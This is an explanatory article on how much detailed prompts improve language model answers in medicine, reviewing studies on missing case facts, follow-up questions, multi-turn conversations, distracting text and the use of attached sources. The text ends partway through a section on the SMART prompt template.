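# When detailed prompts improve language model answers in medicine and other high-stakes work, and when they do not

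## What a detailed prompt contains, and what counts as a better answer

A prompt is the text a person gives to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. It includes the question, any instructions and any attached documents. Prompt engineering is the practice of writing and revising prompts so that the answers suit the user's purpose. Clinicians use these models to draft discharge summaries, list possible diagnoses and write leaflets for patients, and lawyers use them for similar work with contracts and case law. These users often hear that they should be specific, stating more in the prompt and leaving less for the model to fill in.

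*Prompt Engineering as an Important Emerging Skill for Medical Professionals* (Meskó, 2023) is an early tutorial for clinicians, written when ChatGPT's training data ended in November 2021. It recommends being "as specific as possible" because a more specific prompt will probably get a more accurate and focused response. As an example, it replaces "Tell me about heart disease" with "What are the most common risk factors for coronary artery disease?" The second prompt asks a narrower question, so the answer is more focused, but Meskó cites no experiment testing whether it is also more accurate.

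*Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists "explicitness and specificity" first among its five principles for clinicians, and "Be clear and specific" still came first in the general advice in OpenAI's *Prompt engineering best practices for ChatGPT* in 2026.

### How a prompt shapes the answer

A language model works by continuing text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn one into a chat assistant. In pre-training, they train the model to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. To accurately predict the rest of a worked solution to 347 × 28, for example, the model needs a working method for multiplication. Given a script in which a user has asked a question and an assistant is about to reply, the pre-trained model writes the assistant's reply. In post-training, developers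 reinforce helpful and accurate replies and discourage others. The model still continues text, but those helpful and accurate replies are now more likely.

Each detail in a prompt changes what text is likely to come next, and the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open according to tendencies from training. A bare question about treatment for diabetes will probably draw an overview suited to an average adult with type 2 diabetes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's commentary on its public rules for model behaviour, calls these tendencies "defaults", the assistant's "best guess" where nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI adds that the assistant can rely only on what the current interaction contains and rarely knows the person's full situation. If a doctor knows a kidney test result but has not typed it, and no connected record supplies it, the result does not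 affect the answer.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. For example, if a prompt for a leaflet about a new blood thinner doesn't say that the leaflet must tell patients when to call a doctor, some of the resulting leaflets will include this and others won't. Linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language, according to the literature review in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). Listeners mostly fill the gaps sensibly. Models often do too, although Yang and colleagues found their handling of unstated requirements less stable than their handling of stated ones. Newer models also ask for missing information. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context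 and asks the user a focused question when the answer could change the outcome. That makes a thin prompt less of a problem than it was in 2023, though a model can hardly ask about every fact a doctor knows.

A prompt usually contains more than the user's words. The operator of a product usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before what the user writes. A hospital's chatbot might have a page of these instructions that patients can't see. OpenAI wants its models to give priority to the company's fixed rules, then to the product developer's instructions, then to the user's. A hidden instruction can therefore override a patient's carefully worded request.

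The same prompt can produce different answers by chance. Anthropic's *Glossary* defines temperature as a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Reis, Lenz and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Applications of Large Language Models for Health Care Professionals and Scientists*, asked GPT-4 for a joke three times at temperature 0 and got the same joke each time except for one word. The jokes varied more at higher temperatures. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the same prompt will produce another.

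Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have partly removed control over temperature. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and users cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* similarly says that thinking is always on and that an effort setting controls its depth. Experimenters have often set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable answers, but GPT-6 Astra users cannot set it.

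### Five kinds of detail

"Be specific" can mean at least five things, and people who follow the advice tend to add several at once.

| Kind of detail | What it supplies | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Case facts | The situation, including why the person is asking | "She is 72, takes warfarin and has fallen twice this year." |
| Sources | Documents or data that the answer should rest on | "Use the attached trial report." |
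| Output requirements | A property that the answer must have | "Give the percentage of patients who had side effects." |
| Method instructions | How the model should go about the work | "Act as a cardiologist and rule out life-threatening causes first." |
| Cautionary instructions | A guard against error | "If the letter gives no dose, say so and do not guess." |

Other schemes divide prompts differently. Reis and colleagues sort prompt advice into task, context and desired output. OpenAI's 2026 guide for ordinary users, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*, lists a goal, context, an output format and boundaries, all optional. These schemes are useful for filling in a template but too coarse for judging evidence, because "context" covers both the patient's history and the trial report, which serve quite different purposes.

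Case facts can change which answer is correct. A drug that suits most people with type 2 diabetes may be wrong for a man whose kidneys are failing, and a model can't learn from training which patient the question is about. Sources change where the content comes from. If the prompt gives only a document's name and not its text, the model works from memory unless it can search. An output requirement, such as a request for a percentage, adds no knowledge and only makes that kind of content more likely to appear. This is fine when an attached report gives the percentage, but when no source does, the model may fabricate one, meaning that it presents false content as fact.

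Instructions about method seem to go out of date fastest. OpenAI's rules used to advise models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, and OpenAI now reports that its models learn to do so in training. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers to review instructions written for older models, which are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse, but it also recommends telling the model why you want something. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly recommends describing the outcome, the constraints, the available evidence and the contents of the final answer, and leaving out most of the steps. Both guides are based on the companies' own experience with their models, and neither gives medical results.

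A cautionary instruction is more text for the model to continue from. It can make a bad answer less likely, but nothing in the way a model produces text guarantees that it will follow the instruction.

Tutorials mostly show these kinds of detail mixed together. Liu and colleagues replace "What are the treatment options for diabetes?" with a long prompt about a 50-year-old man who has type 2 diabetes, heart disease and moderate kidney disease, and who cannot tolerate metformin, the usual first drug. These are case facts. The prompt also names two 2023 guidelines as sources, without including their text, and sets an output requirement by asking for a comparison of the heart and kidney benefits of two classes of drug. The answer will almost certainly be more useful to the man's doctor than a general overview. Finding out which details made the difference would require adding them one at a time,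 which Liu and colleagues had no reason to do in a tutorial.

Reis and colleagues come closer to an experiment, though a very small one. They asked ChatGPT for the latest developments in quantum computing and got an answer that quoted three sources. When they told it to search the web for research from 2023, the answer drew on six. When they also asked for confidence levels, sources and a table, they got a long answer with five references. Asking for at least ten sources produced twelve, in eight brief paragraphs. The added instructions changed how many sources appeared, though part of the difference may be luck because they show only one answer per prompt. They do not report whether the answers became more accurate.

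### Three measures of a better answer

Accuracy is the share of answers, or of claims within an answer, that are correct. Completeness is the share of the necessary information that an answer includes. Over-simplification is omitting numbers, qualifiers or limits that would change a reader's conclusion. Overgeneralisation is a form of over-simplification in which a summary claims more than its source does.

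An invented example shows how these come apart. Imagine a trial of a new drug in people over 65 who have already had one stroke. Over two years, 10% of those on a dummy pill have a second stroke, against 8% of those on the drug. Serious bleeding affects 1% on the dummy pill and 3% on the drug. Nobody with kidney disease takes part. A patient needs the benefit, the harm and who was in the trial. Asked what the trial found, a model answers:

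"Over two years, the drug cut second strokes from 10% to 8%."

This is accurate and badly incomplete, with one item out of three. The user adds an output requirement, asking the model to cover side effects and who can take the drug, in plain words. The new answer is:

"The drug helps prevent strokes in older people. It can cause bleeding. It is suitable for most patients."

The second answer covers all three topics, so by a simple count completeness has risen from one in three to three in three. Accuracy has fallen, because the trial never showed that the drug suits most patients. The answer also overgeneralises from older people with a previous stroke to all older people. Its worst fault is leaving out the figures. For every hundred patients, the drug prevented two strokes and caused two serious bleeds, so whether to take it is a close decision, which a reader of the second answer would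 not know. A strict grader who required the numbers would score its completeness at zero, so a study's results can depend a good deal on how it counts completeness.

Everyday checklists can miss this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise*, a guide for office workers, sensibly suggests checking an output for accuracy, completeness, format, tone and clearly labelled guesses, and it rightly separates accuracy from completeness. But an output without the lost figures would pass all five checks unless the user had listed those figures in advance as required points.

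Studies of prompts report their results in two ways that are easy to misread. A fall from 10% to 8%, for example, is a fall of two percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. It is also a fall of 20%, since two is a fifth of ten, and headlines usually use this larger figure.

The other is the odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. A value of 1 means no difference. The odds of a second stroke are 8 to 92 with the drug and 10 to 90 without it, so the odds ratio is about 0.78. That is close to the plain ratio of 0.8 because strokes are fairly rare in both groups. The two ratios differ more when events are common. If 40 of 100 summaries drop the numbers under one prompt and 60 of 100 under another, the second prompt produces the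 fault one and a half times as often, but the odds ratio is 2.25. Reading an odds ratio as "times as likely" therefore exaggerates the effect when events are common.

### Why high stakes change the question

Picking the prompt with the better average score is reasonable for most office work, but in medicine the average can mislead because it weights every error equally, however serious.

Suppose two versions of a prompt for answering patients' questions about pain are each tried on 1,000 questions. The first produces 900 good answers and 100 that are too vague to help. The second also requires every answer to name a painkiller the patient can buy. It produces 950 good answers, but three of the 50 bad ones recommend ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. The added requirement increased the number of good answers but also caused the dangerous ones.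 A hospital might still use the second prompt if another part of its system checked each patient's medicines, but it could not make that decision from the two averages.

Errors like these are also hard to find. Yang and colleagues observe that some requirements are critical but rarely broken, such as the requirement that a travel assistant never suggest dangerous activities. People who write prompts by trial and error look at a handful of outputs, fix what looks wrong and stop when nothing does, so they can easily miss a rare failure. OpenAI recommends that office workers test accuracy with five to ten questions whose answers they already know. That will expose a prompt that is generally bad. But if an error occurs in three of every thousand answers, a ten-question test would miss it about 97% of the time, and a hundred-question test about 74% of the time.

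## Give the model the facts of the case

Case facts are the only details in a prompt that nothing else in it can replace, because a role, format or warning can't supply a symptom the user left out.

In a 2024 experiment, two people each asked GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, about the same invented case. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The case was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and a sudden start is its best-known warning sign. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) presents the pair as an example of a model reacting inconsistently to similar messages. Chance may have played a part, since each person had only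 one conversation, but the messages also differed in a detail a doctor would have listened for.

Clumsy wording seems to do much less harm. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* gave 15 models complete instructions, either as the original text or as disjointed bullet points with the same facts. The models scored 95% as high with the bullet points as with the original text. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question about chest X-rays in four wordings and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 0.95 when the prompt also included earlier reports, and about 0.75 when the text and the image sometimes conflicted. Llama 3.2, a weaker model, scored 0.28 and 0.55 respectively.

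### What happened when people described the case themselves

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to act as the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

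The loss came in two stages of similar size. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the whole scenario and asked it directly, it named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases. When participants described the scenario, it named one in 65.7% of conversations, a drop of 29 points. Participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their own final answers, a further drop of at least 31 points. The other two models showed the same pattern.

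| Model | Model alone, whole scenario supplied | Model in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, details that could have pointed to the answer.

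Missing facts probably don't explain all of the first drop. In the direct test, each model was asked to name every relevant condition, while several participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which tend to get narrow replies.

The second drop is different because the model had already made a useful suggestion and the user didn't take it up. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, hardly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. A fuller description might have helped here too, by letting the model offer a shorter and better set of suggestions, but the study didn't test that.

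The control group did better at naming conditions. Its odds of success were 1.76 times those of the people using models, roughly the difference between 46% and 33%. All four groups did about equally poorly at choosing what to do next, with 43% correct overall.

Ordinary testing would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly passed. For several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient, a cheap and common way to test medical chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. How often they did so in a given scenario was unrelated to how often people did. Most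 other experiments on missing facts use written cases or simulated patients, so their results are better evidence of how models perform than of how well the public would do using them.

The participants talked to the models between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical exams but are unsure whether people using them will also do better. The participants were also acting out written scenarios, so they only had to pass on the text in front of them. A real patient feels the symptoms but may not know which ones matter.

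### What each missing fact costs

In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) removed one type of information at a time from 469 diagnostic cases and gave the rest to Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without the laboratory results, 16.6 without the imaging results, 7.2 without the symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination. The ranking may partly reflect the choice of cases, since teaching cases often depend on one decisive test and a family doctor's typical case might not. Still, a clinician who describes the complaint carefully but omits yesterday's blood results has probably left out the most useful information.

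Another experiment, in *Medical Misinformation in AI-Assisted Self-Diagnosis* (2025), tested the effect of leaving one sentence out of a question. Researchers put 94 medical exam questions to GPT-4 without the answer options, and six assessors, three of them medical experts, unanimously judged 29 of the answers correct. The researchers then removed each sentence of those 29 questions in turn, apart from the final question, which gave 152 shortened versions. All six assessors still accepted the answer to 61% of them. The paper calls this robust because it set the pass mark at 60%. For a patient, it means that leaving out one sentence spoiled a previously correct answer about two times in five, though some of that loss may come from assessors disagreeing with each other, since only a unanimous verdict counted.

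In radiology, adding a few details about the patient improved models' readings considerably but did not make them reliable. Marc von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, showed seven models from 2024 and 2025 the same 180 images twice. The first prompt asked only for the most likely diagnosis. The second added the type of scan and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Accuracy rose from 10.6% to 24.0%, and the share of readings with fabricated findings fell from 81.4% to 67.4%. (The paper also gives 83.5% for the readings without context, but its count of 1,026 out of 1,260 is 81.4%.) The second prompt also asked which finding had led to the diagnosis, so the added details may not account for all of the improvement.

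The improvement also does not show that the models read the images better. They often justified a diagnosis from the symptoms or the patient's age without pointing to anything in the picture, and the added context turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Health Imaging's *Prompts matter*, a news report on a study of brain scans, supports this. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, reached its best accuracy of 69% when the prompt combined the image, marks on the image, the medical history and a written description of what the scan showed. The description and the history made the most difference, but writing that description is already much of the radiologist's work.

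### Having the model ask

Patients often don't know which facts matter, so one obvious remedy is for the model to ask. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, using four cases that open vaguely. In one, the patient begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" but has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. In July 2026 the researchers ran the cases on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with and without a system prompt that told the model to ask the few questions whose answers were most likely to change how urgent the case seemed before giving advice.

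Without the instruction, 9 of 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything, compared with none when it was included. The instruction was much less successful at bringing out the decisive fact. A simulated patient answered only what the model asked, and the script eventually revealed the skipped insulin. Before that point, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. Once the script revealed the skipped insulin, all the models recognised the danger. The test was very small, with one run per model and condition, but it shows that a model can follow an instruction to ask questions and still not ask the right one.

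Models also stop asking for information too early in larger tests. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. The models had to request each piece of clinical information, over three rounds that ran from the first visit to the long-term treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher (correlation 0.69). The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, and they often did not read the genetic results that decide the treatment.

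That correlation doesn't prove that more requests would have raised the scores, because a stronger model may both ask more and reason better. The final round also required a more exact diagnosis. The study does show that a model can give a convincing explanation without having looked far enough, since 91% of the reasoning that the researchers scored met a published standard for good clinical reasoning. In the simulated triage interviews in *ELICITED* (2026), most models collected the obvious facts, and differences between them appeared in later rounds. Models that mixed targeted questions with open ones, which let the patient volunteer details, tended to gather more information.

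Wong and colleagues' program calculates which question to ask. It has the model list possible diagnoses with a probability *p* for each. It measures the uncertainty in the list by its entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*, which is zero when one diagnosis is certain and grows as more diagnoses become equally likely. It then estimates how much the answer to each candidate question would lower the entropy on average, and asks the question with the largest expected drop.

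Suppose four diagnoses are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. A question that splits them two and two leaves 1 bit whatever the answer. A question that can only confirm or exclude one of them leaves 0 bits a quarter of the time and 1.58 bits otherwise, an average of 1.19 bits. So the program chooses the first question. It also treats related diseases as partly the same, so it gains little from telling two kinds of pneumonia apart.

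In one of their examples, a 50-year-old man has had severe lower chest pain for an hour. Most of the ten ordinary questions were about the heart, the lungs and blood clots, and they led to a heart diagnosis. The calculated questions included whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had been drinking, and they led to the right answer, acute pancreatitis. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with the imaging results removed, ordinary follow-up questions raised accuracy by about 1 point and calculated ones by 23.7. With the laboratory results removed, the gains were about 2 points and 11.5. The gap was smaller when the researchers removed all six types of information. Ordinary questions then recovered about 21 points and calculated ones 27, since almost any sensible question helps when almost everything is missing.

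Even a well-chosen question may change a model's confidence more than its accuracy. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic cases, each presented with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a doctor, and they did not all make the same choice in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model, asked for more in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence.

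When Qwen chose its own question, it then made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% when the researchers revealed a random fact. But its diagnoses were no more accurate, with 64.8% correct compared with 66.7%. The 105 comparisons are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

### Facts that arrive in pieces

When a model asks for missing facts, they arrive over several messages. The main experiment in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested the effect of this by taking complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and having a simulated user reveal them one fact at a time. For example, the simulated user began a problem about making snowballs with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later said how many Jay could make in an hour and how fast they melted.

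Splitting an instruction over several messages lowered performance by an average of 39% across the 15 models, and even two messages were enough to lower it. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0% with the original instruction, 90.9% with the same facts in one bullet list and 59.1% when the facts came one by one. The two reasoning models did no better than the others. Models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep those assumptions when the real facts arrived.

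None of these tasks was medical, but Braitsch and colleagues saw something similar in their cancer cases. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 were still not fully right in the last round. The stronger models did much better, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors.

Repeating all the facts in a final message helped GPT-4o only partly, raising its score from 59.1% to 76.6%, presumably because its earlier attempts were still in the conversation. It therefore makes sense for a clinician who has gathered the facts by going back and forth to start a new conversation with all of them in the first message.

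Developers can also reduce the problem. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report losses of up to 65% in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, and greatly reduced them by training a model to keep a short running summary of what it has learned. *Found in Conversation* (2026) concludes that training can largely close the gap, and *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that a separate step that rewrites vague messages as explicit instructions also reduces it. Advice to start afresh may therefore matter less with each new generation of models.

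### When extra facts do not help

Irrelevant details in a prompt can make a model's answers less accurate. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) took a set of medical exam questions and added to each an irrelevant sentence containing a term from one of the wrong answers. In a case about a confused man who smelled of alcohol, the added sentence was about his aunt's friend, who carries sweets because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o wrongly diagnosed low blood sugar and cited the sweets. Accuracy fell by 17.9% in the worst-affected model, but by only 3.7% to 3.8% on average in proprietary models. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

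Distracting sentences still mislead some models. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) wrote distracting sentences that each pointed towards a particular wrong answer. Their program finds the sentence that most influences the answer and blocks the model from using it if the model's internal state marks it as out of place. This raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.8 percentage points, more than any rewording of the prompt did, but lowered it by about 2 points on questions that had no distraction. The method requires access to the model's internals, which chat users don't have.

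Stronger models cope better with irrelevant text. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five irrelevant earlier reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, to chest X-ray cases. Accuracy fell from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, but only from 86% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 86% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro. Since Llama lost 20 points without laboratory results, these small drops suggest that it is better to include a fact when in doubt, at least with a leading model. False text is far more dangerous than irrelevant text. When Restrepo and colleagues swapped in the notes of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%.

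Remarks that play down the symptoms can also do harm. Hua and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in which friends or relatives in the scenario played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases these remarks shifted the advice, mostly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. The estimate is uncertain (3.7 to 36.6), but even the low end is a large effect. A user can reasonably report the patient's symptoms without the family's opinion of them.

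Extra context can introduce new mistakes even when it is relevant and correct. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on helping patients through a care procedure. The models' mean error fell from 68% to 63% when the researchers added a description of the procedure, and to 55% when they also added a handout on care after the operation. But with the procedure in the prompt, a larger share of the remaining errors were premature answers. The models could now identify the next step, and sent patients on to it without establishing whether the patients had finished the current one.

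## Name the sources and say what the answer must keep

A model may write as if a document attached to its prompt were not there. *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries* (Ahamed, Ash and Matthews, 2026) reports an extreme case of this.

The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain the risks of six procedures to an average patient: chemotherapy, X-ray, CT scan, ultrasound, mammography and liver biopsy. For each procedure, they had a Harvard Health Publishing article for patients and a scientific paper with risk data that the article lacked. They listed 50 items that the papers could add to the summaries and counted how many appeared there.

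With both documents uploaded, a plain prompt told the model to imagine being a doctor and write an easy-to-understand explanation within a word limit. It mentioned neither document, and none of the 50 items appeared. An explicit prompt kept the role and the word limit but gave the article's filename as the text to rewrite. It also gave the paper's filename and said the model "may also include useful details" from it if they made things clearer or added important risk information. With this prompt, 47 of the 50 items appeared.

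| Items from the scientific papers | Plain prompt | Explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Side effects missing from the article | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Research findings and recommendations | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

### What happened to the chemotherapy figures

The chemotherapy paper reported weakness in 95% of patients, fatigue in 90%, nausea in 77%, hair loss in 76%, vomiting in 75%, dry mouth in 74% and memory impairment in 14%. In Ahamed and colleagues' example of a failed summary, patients read that they "may feel very tired or weak" and may have nausea, vomiting or hair loss. These statements are true, but "may" could describe a 14% risk or a 95% risk, and a patient deciding whether to work during treatment needs to know which it is.

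The model ignored the paper when it also had the article. That explains only part of the problem, because the model also left out every number when the paper was the only document uploaded, including all eight for chemotherapy. It did keep other things from the paper, such as the idea of a short fast before treatment. The plain prompt was for a short, easy-to-read answer, and numbers seem to be among the first things left out of such answers.

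Oddly, the explicit prompt never asked for numbers either. Permission to add important risk information was apparently enough. A clinician who knows which figures matter can go further and list them:

"Rewrite chemo-leaflet.pdf for a patient about to start treatment. Take the side-effect rates from chemo-study.pdf. Keep the percentages for weakness, nausea, hair loss and memory problems, and say which patients the study covered."

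Ahamed and colleagues didn't test a prompt like this, so its advantage over simple permission is a guess. The list is certainly useful for checking the output, though. The prompt includes the last request because the 95% figure comes from one 2014 study, and a leaflet that applies it to all chemotherapy overgeneralises.

### How far to trust the result

Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap between 0 and 47. Still, the 50 items sit in only six summaries, and items in the same summary tend to appear or vanish together, so the evidence is closer to six comparisons than to fifty. Ahamed and colleagues ran each prompt once per procedure. All six comparisons went the same way, and a repeat with GPT-5 gave the same zero and roughly the same 94%. (They date all their experiments to December 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the repeat must have come later.)

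The study's design is a bigger worry than chance. Ahamed and colleagues write in one place that every condition had a fresh chat, and in another that the plain and explicit prompts shared one. If the explicit prompt came second in the same chat, the model had already written a summary without the paper's details before the explicit prompt pointed it to the paper. The model would likely have added the missing details, and some of the 47 items would then reflect a second attempt. The researchers also wrote the explicit prompt after seeing the plain one fail, and tested it on the same six procedures.

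Even without those problems, the result would not show which part of the explicit prompt made the difference. The prompt named the article and the paper, allowed the paper's use, and mentioned important risk information. Any one of these might have been enough. Asking for percentages with only the paper uploaded would have been especially informative, because it would have separated the loss of numbers from the confusion over sources.

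The counting is also a little untidy. The tables give chemotherapy 12 items, but the text gives it 9. Using 9 would make the total 44 of 47, which is still 94%. A second person coded only the chemotherapy summaries, in perfect agreement with the first, so nobody double-checked the counts for the other five procedures.

More important for patients, the 94% measures only whether the added items appeared in the summaries. Every prompt had a word limit, typically 200 to 600 words, so those items may have pushed out something from the Harvard article, but the researchers did not report whether this happened. No clinician checked the summaries for accuracy, and no patient read them. One of the items counted as a success is fasting to reduce side effects, which an oncologist might well prefer to leave out of a leaflet.

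The filename is still worth including because it takes only a few words, but there is reason not to expect a jump from 0% to 94%.

### One changed instruction

A cleaner experiment found a smaller gain. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions drawn from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with the relevant guideline sections. The system prompt told the models to answer only from those sections and to attach a word-for-word quote to each claim.

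Most models attached exact quotes to more than 90% of their claims, but the quotes often supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one answer it recommended telling a pregnant woman about low-dose aspirin, started from 12 weeks, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). The quote covered the drug, the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. When the researchers had another model search the same guideline sections for the missing support, Opus 5's figure rose to 85.1%, so it had mostly quoted too little rather than made things up.

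Zhang and colleagues changed only one request in the prompt, from "a SHORT verbatim passage" to a passage that supports "EVERY point the claim makes". Among claims that had an exact quote, the share with full support rose for all 14 models, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. The quotes were about 27% longer.

This gain is also somewhat overstated. Counting all claims, including those with no usable quote, scores rose by an average of about 9 points over the original run. But for ten of the 14 models, that run was the lowest of three runs of the original prompt. Opus 5, for example, scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%. Measured against the average of the three runs, the gain is about 7 points, which is still a good result for changing one instruction.

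The stricter instruction didn't help every model. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the weakest in the test, fell from 13.2% to 8.3% of claims fully supported because it attached exact quotes to fewer claims.

A model judged whether each quote backed its claim, and it agreed with each of two human annotators on about nine in ten of 70 sampled cases. A claim with perfect support from an outdated guideline can still be wrong, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The benefit to a clinician is that comparing a sentence with the passage beside it takes seconds.

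### When the plain prompt already states the requirements

Detail adds less when the shorter prompt already contains what matters. Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, used Qwen 2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to find 16 signs and symptoms in Dutch emergency reports on patients with abdominal pain. Even their minimal prompt named the symptom, listed the permitted answers and included the rules that human annotators followed, such as not counting vomiting as nausea.

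The researchers then used 100 reports to test other additions to the prompt, one at a time: a role, the type of report, a limit to one section, exclusions, abbreviations and explanations. They kept whatever helped and tested the resulting prompts on 236 other reports. That makes the result more trustworthy than one from a prompt tuned and tested on the same cases.

Sensitivity, the share of findings in the reports that the model picked up, rose from 0.810 to 0.859. Accuracy rose from 0.910 to 0.929, compared with 0.961 and 0.951 for two emergency doctors. Most of the gains came from adding abbreviations, explanations and exclusions to the prompt. Dutch doctors write "N+" for nausea and "N−" for its absence, which a newcomer to the ward would also need to be told. Once the prompt explained this, accuracy for nausea rose from 0.82 to 0.94.

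For five of the 16 symptoms, including fever and loss of appetite, no added element beat the minimal prompt. Accuracy on whether the pain was getting better or worse fell from 0.88 to 0.74 when the prompt limited the model to one section of the report. Accuracy on whether the pain had moved to the lower right of the abdomen fell from 0.91 to 0.77 when an exclusion was added.

The worst result was for how the pain began. The prompt told the model to answer "not reported" if the report didn't include this, but the model often inferred a sudden or gradual start anyway. Accuracy rose only from 0.65 to 0.67, while both doctors scored above 0.95.

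Small gains in extraction can still matter when the results are used for prediction. Schipper and colleagues fed the extracted symptoms into a separate program that predicts appendicitis. They scored the program by the probability that it ranks a random patient with appendicitis above a random patient without it. It scored 0.871 with symptoms from the minimal prompts and 0.911 with symptoms from the optimised prompts, which was close to the 0.917 and 0.924 it scored with the doctors' readings. The test included only 68 patients.

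### Why a bundle of changes teaches little

Schipper and colleagues tried their additions separately, so they could tell which ones helped. Many prompt studies don't do this. Vaira, Lechien and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Chatbot Responses in Health Care*, tested a template called SMART (Seeker, Mission, AI Role, Register and Targeted Question). The user states who is asking, why, what role the model should play and what style of language it should use, then asks the question.

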